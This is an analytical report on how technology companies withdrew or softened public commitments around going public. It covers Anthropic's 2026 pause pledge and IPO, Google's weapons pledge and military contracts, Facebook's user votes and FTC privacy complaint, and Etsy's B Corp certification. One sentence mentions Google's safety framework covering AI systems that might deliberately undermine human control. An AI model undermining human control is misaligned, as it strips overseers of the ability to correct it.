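# Corporate safety commitments withdrawn or softened before a stock listing, and how to assess them

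## Safety pledges and the steps by which a company goes public

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, dropped a public pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

Technology companies often publish safety or ethics pledges while they are private and revise them around the time they raise money or sell shares to the public. The timing alone does not establish that the coming sale caused the revision. Anthropic, for example, argued that a developer which slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. That may be the whole explanation, but it is hard to separate from a commercial one, since a company that falls behind its rivals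 is worth less to investors. An assessment therefore has to consider what such a sequence shows about why a company revised a pledge and whether it ever meant to keep it.

A commitment is a public statement that a company will or will not do something, specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. Many statements about safety are too vague to meet that definition. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports one example, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for prospective investors that the company must manage the technology's risks carefully. Softening is any revision that leaves a company freer than before, whether or not the company had good reasons. An initial public offering (IPO), also known as listing or going public, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public.

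### How hard a pledge is to undo

Pledges differ in who must agree before a company can drop them. The hardest to undo is usually a provision in the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state where it incorporates. In Delaware, the legal home of many US technology companies, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Anthropic's charter has nevertheless changed, according to a comparison of versions by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Its stated purpose in 2021 was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which was changed in later versions to "for the long term benefit of humanity". Private companies need not publish their charters, but the state supplies copies, which is how Zach Stein-Perlman obtained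 the Anthropic versions he shared online.

A contract or a regulator's order comes next. A company cannot release itself from either. It stays bound until the other party agrees to release it, the regulator or a court lifts the order, or the term runs out. A breach can bring damages or penalties. A contract ranks below the charter because the two parties can rewrite it in private without asking shareholders. This ranking is rough, since founders who control most of the votes may find it easier to change a charter than to get a regulator to lift an order.

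For other policies, only the board of directors can approve changes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects part of the board. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. These rules make revisions visible, but the company has still revised the policy often. The changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including four in the four and a half months after the February 2026 rewrite.

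A framework that management can publish on its own is even easier to change, because the people who wrote it can replace it. Most AI developers' pledges about dangerous capabilities are in documents called safety frameworks, which set out what the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds it. The name is a poor guide to how firmly the company has bound itself. Anthropic (2026) called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing the February rewrite, but the policy requires board approval, which makes it harder to change than a framework that managers can edit alone.

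An executive's statement in an interview, a letter or a post comes last. No procedure is needed to undo it. The executive can contradict it later or leave the company, and a successor may not feel bound by it.

This ranking measures only how many people can block a change, not how much a pledge demands, and Anthropic's more demanding pledge was the easier one to change. The charter clause about humanity's benefit is hard to remove, but it is so broad that an outsider would struggle to show a breach. The pledge to pause was far more definite, but the board could drop it without a shareholder vote.

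### Forms of softening

Suppose a delivery drone maker publishes this pledge: "We will ground every model that fails an independent crash test." The company could soften it in at least six ways.

| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence is missing from the next edition of the safety policy. |
| Added condition | "We will ground every model that fails an independent crash test, provided our main competitors do the same." |
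| Narrower scope | "We will ground every model over 10 kilograms that fails an independent crash test." |
| Redefined trigger | The sentence stays, but "fails" now means two failed tests in a row. |
| Goal in place of duty | "We aim to ground models that fail an independent crash test." |
| Silent lapse | The sentence stays on the website, and the company stops paying for crash tests. |

Some ways of weakening a pledge are harder to detect than others. Anyone with an archived copy can find a deletion. A reader who checks only the main promise and skips the definitions can miss a redefined trigger. When a company stops keeping a pledge without announcing it, the text doesn't change, and there is often no date to compare with the timing of a share sale. Any list of pledges that companies revised before going public will therefore tend to omit the ones they silently stopped keeping.

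One revision can also combine several forms. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, for example, deleted one pledge, redefined a threshold and turned some security requirements into recommendations. How much freedom a company gains depends on the old text as well as the new. If the old pledge had an escape clause that let the company relax it under stated conditions, deleting the pledge changes less than headlines might lead readers to think. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic's old policy, but add that many readers had taken the pledge as binding and that the company failed to correct them.

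### From private round to public trading

A company goes public in a series of steps, and the public learns different information at each one. Anthropic's listing took less than six months from the first draft to the start of trading.

Before any of these steps, a company sells shares to investors of its choosing in private rounds. Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr. The company or the press usually announces the valuation and the sum raised, but the contracts and conversations stay private, including anything investors asked about safety policy. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because investors can put pressure on a company before its IPO. Anthropic's February revision came about three months before the May round and almost nine months before the listing.

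The company next submits a draft registration statement on Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. SEC staff can review the draft in private. Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process* explains that this lets the company answer the staff's comments, watch the market, and delay or abandon the IPO without public scrutiny. Companies may announce the submission but do not have to. Anthropic (2026) announced its submission on 1 June 2026, in a notice of a few sentences that gave neither a price nor a number of shares. An announcement shows that the company was preparing to list by that date at the latest. Lawyers, accountants and bankers have to start work well before then, so a company that softened a pledge a few months before the announcement may or may not have already been planning to list.

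The public S-1 is the first long document in the process. Its main part is the prospectus, which covers the company's business, finances, governance and risk factors (things that could go wrong for investors). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October 2026 and does not yet give a share price. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has reason to describe its pledges more carefully there than on its blog.

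The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company that used private review to publish its S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts meeting investors. Anyone studying pledges can then compare the drafts to see when the wording about safety changed. The SEC staff's comment letters and the company's replies become public no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. For Anthropic, that means about 17 December 2026 at the earliest.

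In the investor meetings, or roadshow, executives present the company to large funds and the banks gather orders. Anthropic amended its filing on 10 November, 15 days after the public S-1, to propose an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Fund managers' questions and executives' answers in these meetings mostly stay private, but a company can publish its prepared pitch. Anthropic put a founders' letter, financial highlights and its roadshow video on a public web page. The video has eleven chapters, including one on "frontier and safety research".

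On 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective, Anthropic set the price at $83, above the proposed range, and enlarged the sale to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of them, for roughly $79 billion before the banks' fees, and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million. Once the price is set, the company can issue a final prospectus with no blanks.

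On the first trading day, 19 November, anyone with a brokerage account could buy the shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30. Once listed, a company must publish quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose certain major events. Its shares also have a daily price, so observers can check how investors reacted when it changed a safety policy, which they can't do for a private company.

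The last step is the end of the lock-up, the period in which insiders may not sell their shares. It commonly lasts 180 days, and the prospectus must disclose its terms. Anthropic staggered the dates. According to MarketWatch, directors, officers, staff and former staff, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Up to 1.3 billion more shares become available for sale in four batches between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027, another 1.7 billion after the annual results, and the rest over the following year. Until insiders can sell, much of their wealth depends on the share price. A listing might therefore sway decisions about safety well past the first day of trading, and a study that stops there will miss part of that period.

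### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. This legal form does more to allow directors to pursue that purpose than to let anyone force them to.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The subchapter assigns no weights to these three, so a board might comply whether it gives up revenue to keep a safety pledge or drops the pledge to protect revenue.

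Courts have little room to overrule how a director balances competing interests. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest and fails to balance these interests is not treated as acting in bad faith, so the company can shield its directors from personal damages.

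The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this protection on 29 July 2026, when it dismissed claims by stockholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation. MPower was short of cash and in 2025 accepted a deal that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The stockholders argued that the directors should have sought the highest price, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put price above everything else. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the ruling as the first written decision on these duties in a sale of control. The stockholders complained only about their own financial interests and never argued that the directors had neglected the public benefit, so the ruling leaves open how a court would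 treat a board accused of that.

The freedom that a public benefit charter gives directors matters most when someone makes a very high offer for the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, they would have breached their duties by refusing such a high bid. A public benefit charter would have let them weigh that objection.

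Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Directors owe no duty under the public benefit provisions to the people the company is supposed to benefit. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding by MarketWatch's count, so 2% would be 268 million shares, worth about $22 billion at the offering price, while $2 million would buy roughly 24,000 shares. Listing may expose a company to investors who care only about profit, but it also allows a modest fund or a group of committed individuals to sue over the public benefit. They would still face the deferential standard that defeated MPower's stockholders.

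They might also lack evidence. A public benefit corporation has to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and outside certification is optional. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The public benefit corporations already listed, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic and offer little guide to what its board would do in that case.

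## Google: "Don't be evil" in 2004 and the weapons pledge dropped in 2025

Google listed on 19 August 2004 without a public benefit charter. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, relied on a letter in the prospectus and on shares with extra votes to protect the company's values. Google presented its best-known ethical statement, "Don't be evil", to investors when it listed, and dropped a much firmer pledge, on weapons, more than twenty years later. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened a pledge about nine months before it listed.

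### The founders' letter

In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, under the heading "Don't be evil", Page and Brin told investors that they would be better served in the long term by a company that did "good things for the world even if we forgo some short term gains". Most of the passage is too vague to count as a commitment, but it states definitely that Google did not accept payment for its search results, for including a site in them or for updating a site's entry more often. At the end of the letter, the founders said they would live up to the motto by keeping users' trust and not selling search results. An outsider could have recognised a breach of the promise not to sell results. The passage on the motto does not mention weapons, surveillance or military customers.

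The founders were more specific about short-term profit. They said they would take opportunities that hurt short-term results if shareholders gained in the long term. They would not smooth quarterly earnings, and they would "respectfully decline" if analysts asked for forecasts. They still justified all of this by shareholders' interests, which they said they had a duty to advance. They asked investors for patience but did not claim the freedom that a public benefit charter gives directors.

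Two classes of shares were meant to provide the protection. New investors bought Class A shares, with one vote each, while many existing holders kept Class B shares, with ten. After the IPO, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would control 37.6% of the votes, and the executives and directors together 61.4%. The founders warned buyers that they would have little say in strategy and were making a "long term bet on the team, especially Sergey and me". They also wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world and that the "dual class structure helps ensure that this responsibility is met."

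The arrangement lasted. Ten years after the listing, Fortune (2014) judged that Google was still the founders' company, on paper and in practice.

### What happened to the motto

Google later removed "Don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct but left it at the end. Many people believe that Google deleted it entirely. Fortune (2025), for example, called the line "dead and buried for about seven years now".

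An early version of Google's code of conduct began with "Our informal corporate motto is 'Don't be evil.'" When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in October 2015, Alphabet published a separate code that left out the phrase and asked employees to "do the right thing" instead (Roberts, 2015). Google kept the motto in the preface of its own code until 2018, when it removed it between 21 April and 4 May, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly removes its famous "don't be evil" phrase* (2018). Search Engine Journal counted four uses of the word "evil" before the change and one after it, and called reports of a removal inaccurate. In the remaining use, in the last line, Google still tells staff "don't be evil" and asks them to speak up about anything they think isn't right. Google last updated that code in January 2024.

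The change made the motto less prominent but gave Google little new freedom, because it was unclear what the old preface ruled out. It happened in the same weeks as a staff revolt over military work, though the timing alone does not show that the two were connected. The revolt led to a much more specific pledge.

### Project Maven and the 2018 AI Principles

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. TechSpot reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that dozens had resigned. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI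 Principles.

They contained seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google ruled out designing or deploying AI in four areas:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them.
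3. Tools for collecting or using information in surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The first item left the decision to Google's judgement. The weapons item came closest to a flat prohibition, although the words "principal purpose" left it open to argument whether general-purpose tools were covered. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

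Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions, and tied them to the values in the 2004 founders' letter. But the post also expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the principles. They were near the bottom of the ranking of pledges by how hard they are to undo, with the frameworks that management can rewrite alone.

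### The February 2025 revision

Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025. *Our AI Principles* now has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded uses. It drops the weapons and surveillance items but keeps parts of the other two. Google now says that it will develop and deploy AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", which is close to the old test for harmful technologies. The principles no longer rule out a weapons project, but it has to pass this weighing of benefits and risks and meet general requirements such as testing and human oversight. The old principles used international law and human rights to define work that Google would refuse. The new text instead makes alignment with them one goal of Google's "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence.

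James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced the change in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 countries and international standards bodies had published their own frameworks since 2018. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

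Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the deleted list in their announcement. Readers could find it only in Pichai's 2018 post, which Google left online under a notice of the update. The announcement also presented an expanded version of Google's safety framework, with new material on protecting models from theft and on systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Google added to its policy on dangerous capabilities the same day it dropped its limits on military use, so someone tracking its safety commitments could record that day as either strengthening or weakening them.

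The timing attracted suspicion. Fortune (2025) noted that the new principles came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the post appeared shortly before the annual results. These facts don't establish why Google changed its principles.

Hassabis defended the change in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said, arguing that large language models were now widely available instead of being held by a few companies. This is a serious argument for dropping the pledge, because a military that can get a similar model elsewhere loses little when Google refuses. But it doesn't support the claim that nothing of substance had changed. The 2018 list was also unconditional, since Pichai had not said that Google would stay out of weapons only while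 its rivals did.

Some DeepMind staff objected to that claim in particular. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned, recalls in an essay for Transformer that Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues expressed disappointment.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, accused Google of breaking a promise. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) pointed to press reports that the new language was vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. Senator Edward Markey made a similar complaint in a letter to Google, saying that the blog post came no closer to acknowledging the deletions than a phrase about pursuing AI "responsibly". Google did not restore the list. Its February 2026 progress report said the update reflected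 its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" (Google, 2026). ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, recorded that the wording about human oversight was still in place on 24 September 2026.

### Military contracts since the revision

The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that by the spring of 2026 Google had supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel. Google was also negotiating to put the models on classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents. Their main worry was that Google can't see what users do with a model on a network cut off from the outside, so it would have to trust the military's account of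 how the model was used.

Google signed anyway, and on 1 May the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, listed it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that the terms allow "any lawful purpose" but also state that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard built into the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

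It is unclear whether the 2018 list would have barred this deal. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and injuring people is not its principal purpose. But the old weapons item also covered a technology's "implementation", and Google would have struggled to honour that because, by Turner's account, the contract gives it no veto over how the military uses the model. At the least, employees could have cited the published list when objecting to the contract.

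In its defence, Google says that it "proudly" works with the US military, as it told staff in a memo, and that most of its competitors accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A Google spokesperson told the BBC in October that the company follows its AI Principles when it reviews public-sector contracts, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Those principles are much easier to follow now that they exclude no particular use.

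The protests continued in May, when DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) links the request to the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. Turner left, and writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month and said that Google seemed to have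 no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI.

### Who could have stopped the change

The founders had offered the ten-vote shares as a safeguard for Google's responsibility to the world. Those shares protect the company's leaders from outside investors but do not stop those leaders from revising their own policies, and management could replace the AI Principles without asking shareholders. Pichai cited the prospectus letter in 2018 in support of the weapons pledge, but the letter did not require Google to keep that pledge.

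Employees had more influence than either, at least for a while. In 2018 their petition and resignations helped end the Maven contract and produce the list. In 2026 the open letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but management went ahead. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A pledge that depends on staff pressure may last only as long as staff have leverage.

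Google had no IPO ahead of it in February 2025, so a coming listing cannot explain why it dropped the weapons pledge. It still faced commercial pressure from rivals, investors and a large government customer. Manyika and Hassabis cited global competition as the reason, and Anthropic gave a similar reason a year later, before its listing. Anthropic's IPO may still have influenced its decision, but Google's example shows that a company can soften a pledge and defend the decision in much the same terms when no IPO is in prospect.

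## Facebook and Etsy: pledges given up after listing

Google dropped its weapons pledge more than twenty years after it listed, but Facebook and Etsy gave up pledges much sooner. Facebook ended its users' right to vote on policy changes in December 2012, about seven months after it listed. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, gave up an outside certification of its social and environmental standards in November 2017, about two and a half years after it listed. Neither pledge was strictly about safety, but the cases are useful because the dates are clear and much of the evidence comes from people outside the companies.

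### Facebook's promise of a vote

In early 2009 Facebook was a private company with about 200 million users, and it had just backed down over a change to its terms of service after 150,000 users joined a protest group. On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users would be able to comment and vote on its governing documents. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of all active registered users took part. Later policy changes would also go to a vote if enough people commented on them. The threshold was 7,000 comments, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?*, a scholarly account of the system. Product launches were exempt.

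The promise was specific enough to count as a commitment, since anyone could compare the turnout with the threshold. But the threshold for the first vote, in April 2009, was about 60 million people, roughly a hundred times the number who voted. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers had already called the exercise "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism without giving up any control. Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, spoke of lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% in 2012, which by then meant about 270 million people because the site had grown.

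### The privacy changes of December 2009

Nine months after promising users a say, Facebook made public some information they had chosen to hide. It revised its privacy policy in November 2009 and began changing the site on about 8 December. Until then, users could hide their friend lists from strangers and stop apps used by their friends from collecting their own details. Afterwards, Facebook treated names, profile pictures, gender, friend lists and some other details as public. It soon brought back a way to hide the friend list, but put it where few people would find it.

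Facebook introduced the change through a series of screens called the "Privacy Wizard", where it told users it would "give you more control of your information". The company told the Associated Press that it had discussed the changes with regulators beforehand. A spokesperson told eWeek that the company had gone to "great lengths" to inform people, and that 220 million users had saved their settings through the wizard by 14 December. About 20% of them had kept an old setting for at least one item, but choosing the old settings did not keep a friend list private.

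That same month, the civil liberties group EPIC complained about Facebook to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Associated Press, *Privacy watchdog files complaint against Facebook*, 2009). EPIC later criticised Google's revised AI principles.

### What the regulator's complaint added

Almost two years later, on 29 November 2011, the FTC (2011) published a complaint against Facebook with eight counts, together with a proposed settlement.

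| Count | What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy settings could limit profile information to friends. | Apps that those friends used could still collect it. |
| 2 | The December 2009 changes gave users "more control". | The changes overrode existing settings, and Facebook did not adequately disclose this. |
| 3 | Users could keep certain information private. | Facebook made it public retroactively, without informed consent. |
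| 4 | Apps would receive only the information they needed. | Many apps could collect far more, from 2007 to 2010. |
| 5 | Facebook did not share users' information with advertisers. | Advertisers often received the user ID of people who clicked on their ads. |
| 6 | Facebook had reviewed the apps that carried its "Verified" badge. | Facebook checked their security no more than that of other apps. |
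| 7 | Nobody could see photos and videos after the user deleted the account. | Anyone with the file's web address still could. |
| 8 | Facebook followed the US-EU rules for transferring personal data. | It did not follow their principles of notice and choice. |

A company's posts preserve its wording and its reasons, but they rarely show whether its product worked as promised. Investigators can find that out. The final version of the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), states that Facebook shared user IDs with advertisers from at least September 2008 until 26 May 2010. In April 2010, Facebook was still denying that it gave advertisers any such information. Few users could have discovered the sharing themselves, and comparing old and new policies would not have revealed it, because the pledge failed while its wording stayed the same.

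The FTC also obtained figures on how many people had relied on the settings. By November 2009, about 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their information, and about 2.5 million had let anyone find them in a search but hidden their profile picture. The agency attached dated screenshots and old privacy policies as exhibits, so readers can check what Facebook promised without relying on the company's own account.

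A complaint still gives only one side. The FTC issues one when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and it noted that the complaint was not a finding and that settling was not an admission. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, dissented when the agency finalized the settlement in August 2012. The eight counts also don't establish motive, since an engineer's oversight and a deliberate decision to share data can lead to the same false statement.

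The settlement turned some of Facebook's promises into legal duties. The company had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy choices and submit to independent audits every two years for twenty years. Each violation could cost it up to $16,000. This moved privacy up the ranking of pledges by how hard they are to undo, because managers could rewrite a company policy but not a regulator's order. Facebook could still breach the order, and the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) records that the agency later accused it of doing so.

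The main events in the complaint all happened before the May 2012 listing, some of them several years earlier. Staying unlisted had not made Facebook keep its promises on privacy. None of the eight counts concerned the promise of a vote, which Facebook later withdrew openly and under its own rules.

### The vote that ended voting

Facebook held its second vote in early June 2012, just after it listed. According to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, about 87% of the 342,632 voters wanted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was far below the 30% threshold, so Facebook adopted the new policies.

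Elliot Schrage, the vice president for communications and public policy, announced a review of the voting system when he opened that vote. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) he wrote that Facebook had grown from "a small private company into a newly public one", and that the FTC, the Irish data protection regulator and the SEC now oversaw it. In November he proposed to end voting, writing in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the system had rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality". Facebook would keep a seven-day comment period and add webcasts and a page where users could ask its chief privacy officer questions.

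The existing rules required a vote on this proposal. In December 668,872 people took part, and 589,141 of them, or 88%, voted to keep the documents that gave them voting rights. In *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), EPIC reported 79,731 votes in favour of the change and urged Facebook to withdraw it. Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so a binding result needed over 300 million votes, about 450 times the actual turnout. Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the changes would take effect that day.

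Facebook had a reasonable case that the voting system did not work, since fewer than one user in a thousand voted even after emails and notices in their news feeds. But Facebook had set the 30% threshold itself and kept it as it became harder to reach. Critics quoted in eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* objected to the threshold and to the single week allowed for voting. Facebook's point about regulators is weaker, because the SEC protects investors and the FTC's order dealt with privacy, so neither restored the say over policy that users were losing.

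The 30% rule worked much like an escape clause. It let Facebook overrule large majorities twice in 2012 without breaking its promise, so abolishing the vote gave the company little extra practical freedom, though it no longer had to publish embarrassing results.

Facebook gave its listing as one reason for the review, whereas Google did not mention being a listed company when it dropped its weapons pledge. Schrage presented the listing as a source of extra oversight and did not mention pressure from shareholders. Going public gave Facebook an argument for ending the vote, but it is unclear from Schrage's posts whether investors wanted it to end.

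### Etsy's certification and its deadline

Etsy had been a Certified B Corporation since 2012. B Lab, a nonprofit, awards this certification to companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and publishes their scores. A Certified B Corporation is easily confused with a public benefit corporation, which is a legal form. Etsy was certified, but it was legally an ordinary Delaware corporation.

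B Lab required certified companies incorporated in Delaware to become public benefit corporations within four years of the state's 2013 law or two years of their first certification, whichever was later. B Lab said a company's mission could then "better survive new management, new investors, or even new ownership" (quoted by the lawyer Posner, 2015). Etsy's deadline was in 2017.

In a letter to investors in Etsy's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2015), chief executive Chad Dickerson wrote that companies should use the power of business to create social good, a belief "reflected in our status as a Certified B Corporation". Like Google's founders in 2004, he said that Etsy would not give earnings forecasts. But he did not promise that Etsy would remain certified. In the risk factors, Etsy warned that its reputation could suffer if it lost the certification, "whether by our choice" or by failing B Lab's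 requirements. Dickerson said at the time of the listing that Etsy had no plans to change its legal form, according to the Deccan Herald. Unless B Lab relented, Etsy would therefore lose its certification in 2017.

Etsy could have converted more easily before the listing. Four investment firms held 62.3% of the shares, and Posner points out that some of the largest holders had agreed to vote for conversion if the board proposed it. That obligation ended with the IPO. At the time of the listing, Delaware required the approval of 90% of the shares, which made a vote difficult even for a private company. The state lowered the requirement to two-thirds later in 2015, but by then Etsy would have had to persuade public investors who had not agreed to support conversion.

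When Etsy listed in April 2015 at $16 a share, it had a pledge that it could keep only by taking a step it did not plan to take.

### The activist investors of 2017

An activist investor buys a minority stake in a listed company and presses the board to change its strategy, replace its managers or sell the business. A small stake can be enough because directors have to win re-election and other shareholders may join in, especially when the share price has fallen. Etsy was more exposed to this than Google because its shares carried one vote each and Dickerson owned 2.1% of the company. Its one defence was a board with staggered terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors each year.

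By the spring of 2017, activist investors had good reason to complain about Etsy. Sales on the site rose 14.2% in the first quarter from a year earlier, while operating expenses rose 36.4%, according to Fox Business' *Etsy, Inc. Gets a New CEO and Reports a Loss*. On 2 May the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, called on the company to explore a sale and to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive. The shares were trading at about $11.32, and the fund argued that an immediate sale could bring $15.50 a share and that a better-run Etsy could be worth $30 a share, according to Reuters' *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017).

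Later the same day Etsy reported a quarterly loss of $421,000 and announced that Dickerson would leave. Josh Silverman, a board member, replaced him, and Fred Wilson, a long-serving director, became chairman, according to Reuters' *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). Etsy also cut about 80 jobs, or 8% of its staff. Two more investors, TPG and Dragoneer, then revealed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and pressed Etsy to consider its options. Etsy cut more jobs in June, and Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018) puts the year's total at 230, or 22% of the workforce.

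The board is very unlikely to have found a new chief executive and planned the first cuts in the few hours after the fund published its letters. It may already have heard the same demands in private, or reached the same view of Etsy's results on its own. Shareholder pressure is a more plausible explanation for the later cuts, which came after two larger investors had joined the campaign.

The activists' part in the loss of certification is much less clear. Their reported demands were about growth, costs, governance and a sale, and did not mention B Lab. On 6 April, almost a month before the hedge fund made its campaign public, Gunther (2017), in *B Corporations, at a crossroads*, already thought that the board would probably decline to convert. Dickerson's remark in 2015 suggests the same. Etsy was heading for the lapse before the activists arrived, but they probably made a conversion even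 less likely, since a board fending off calls for a sale had little reason to ask shareholders for more freedom to weigh other interests alongside theirs.

### Etsy's reasons

Silverman announced in November 2017 that Etsy would give up its certification. In his statement, reproduced in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he wrote that Etsy would not convert because doing so was "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", and that its current form gave it "adequate flexibility" to serve everyone with a stake in the business.

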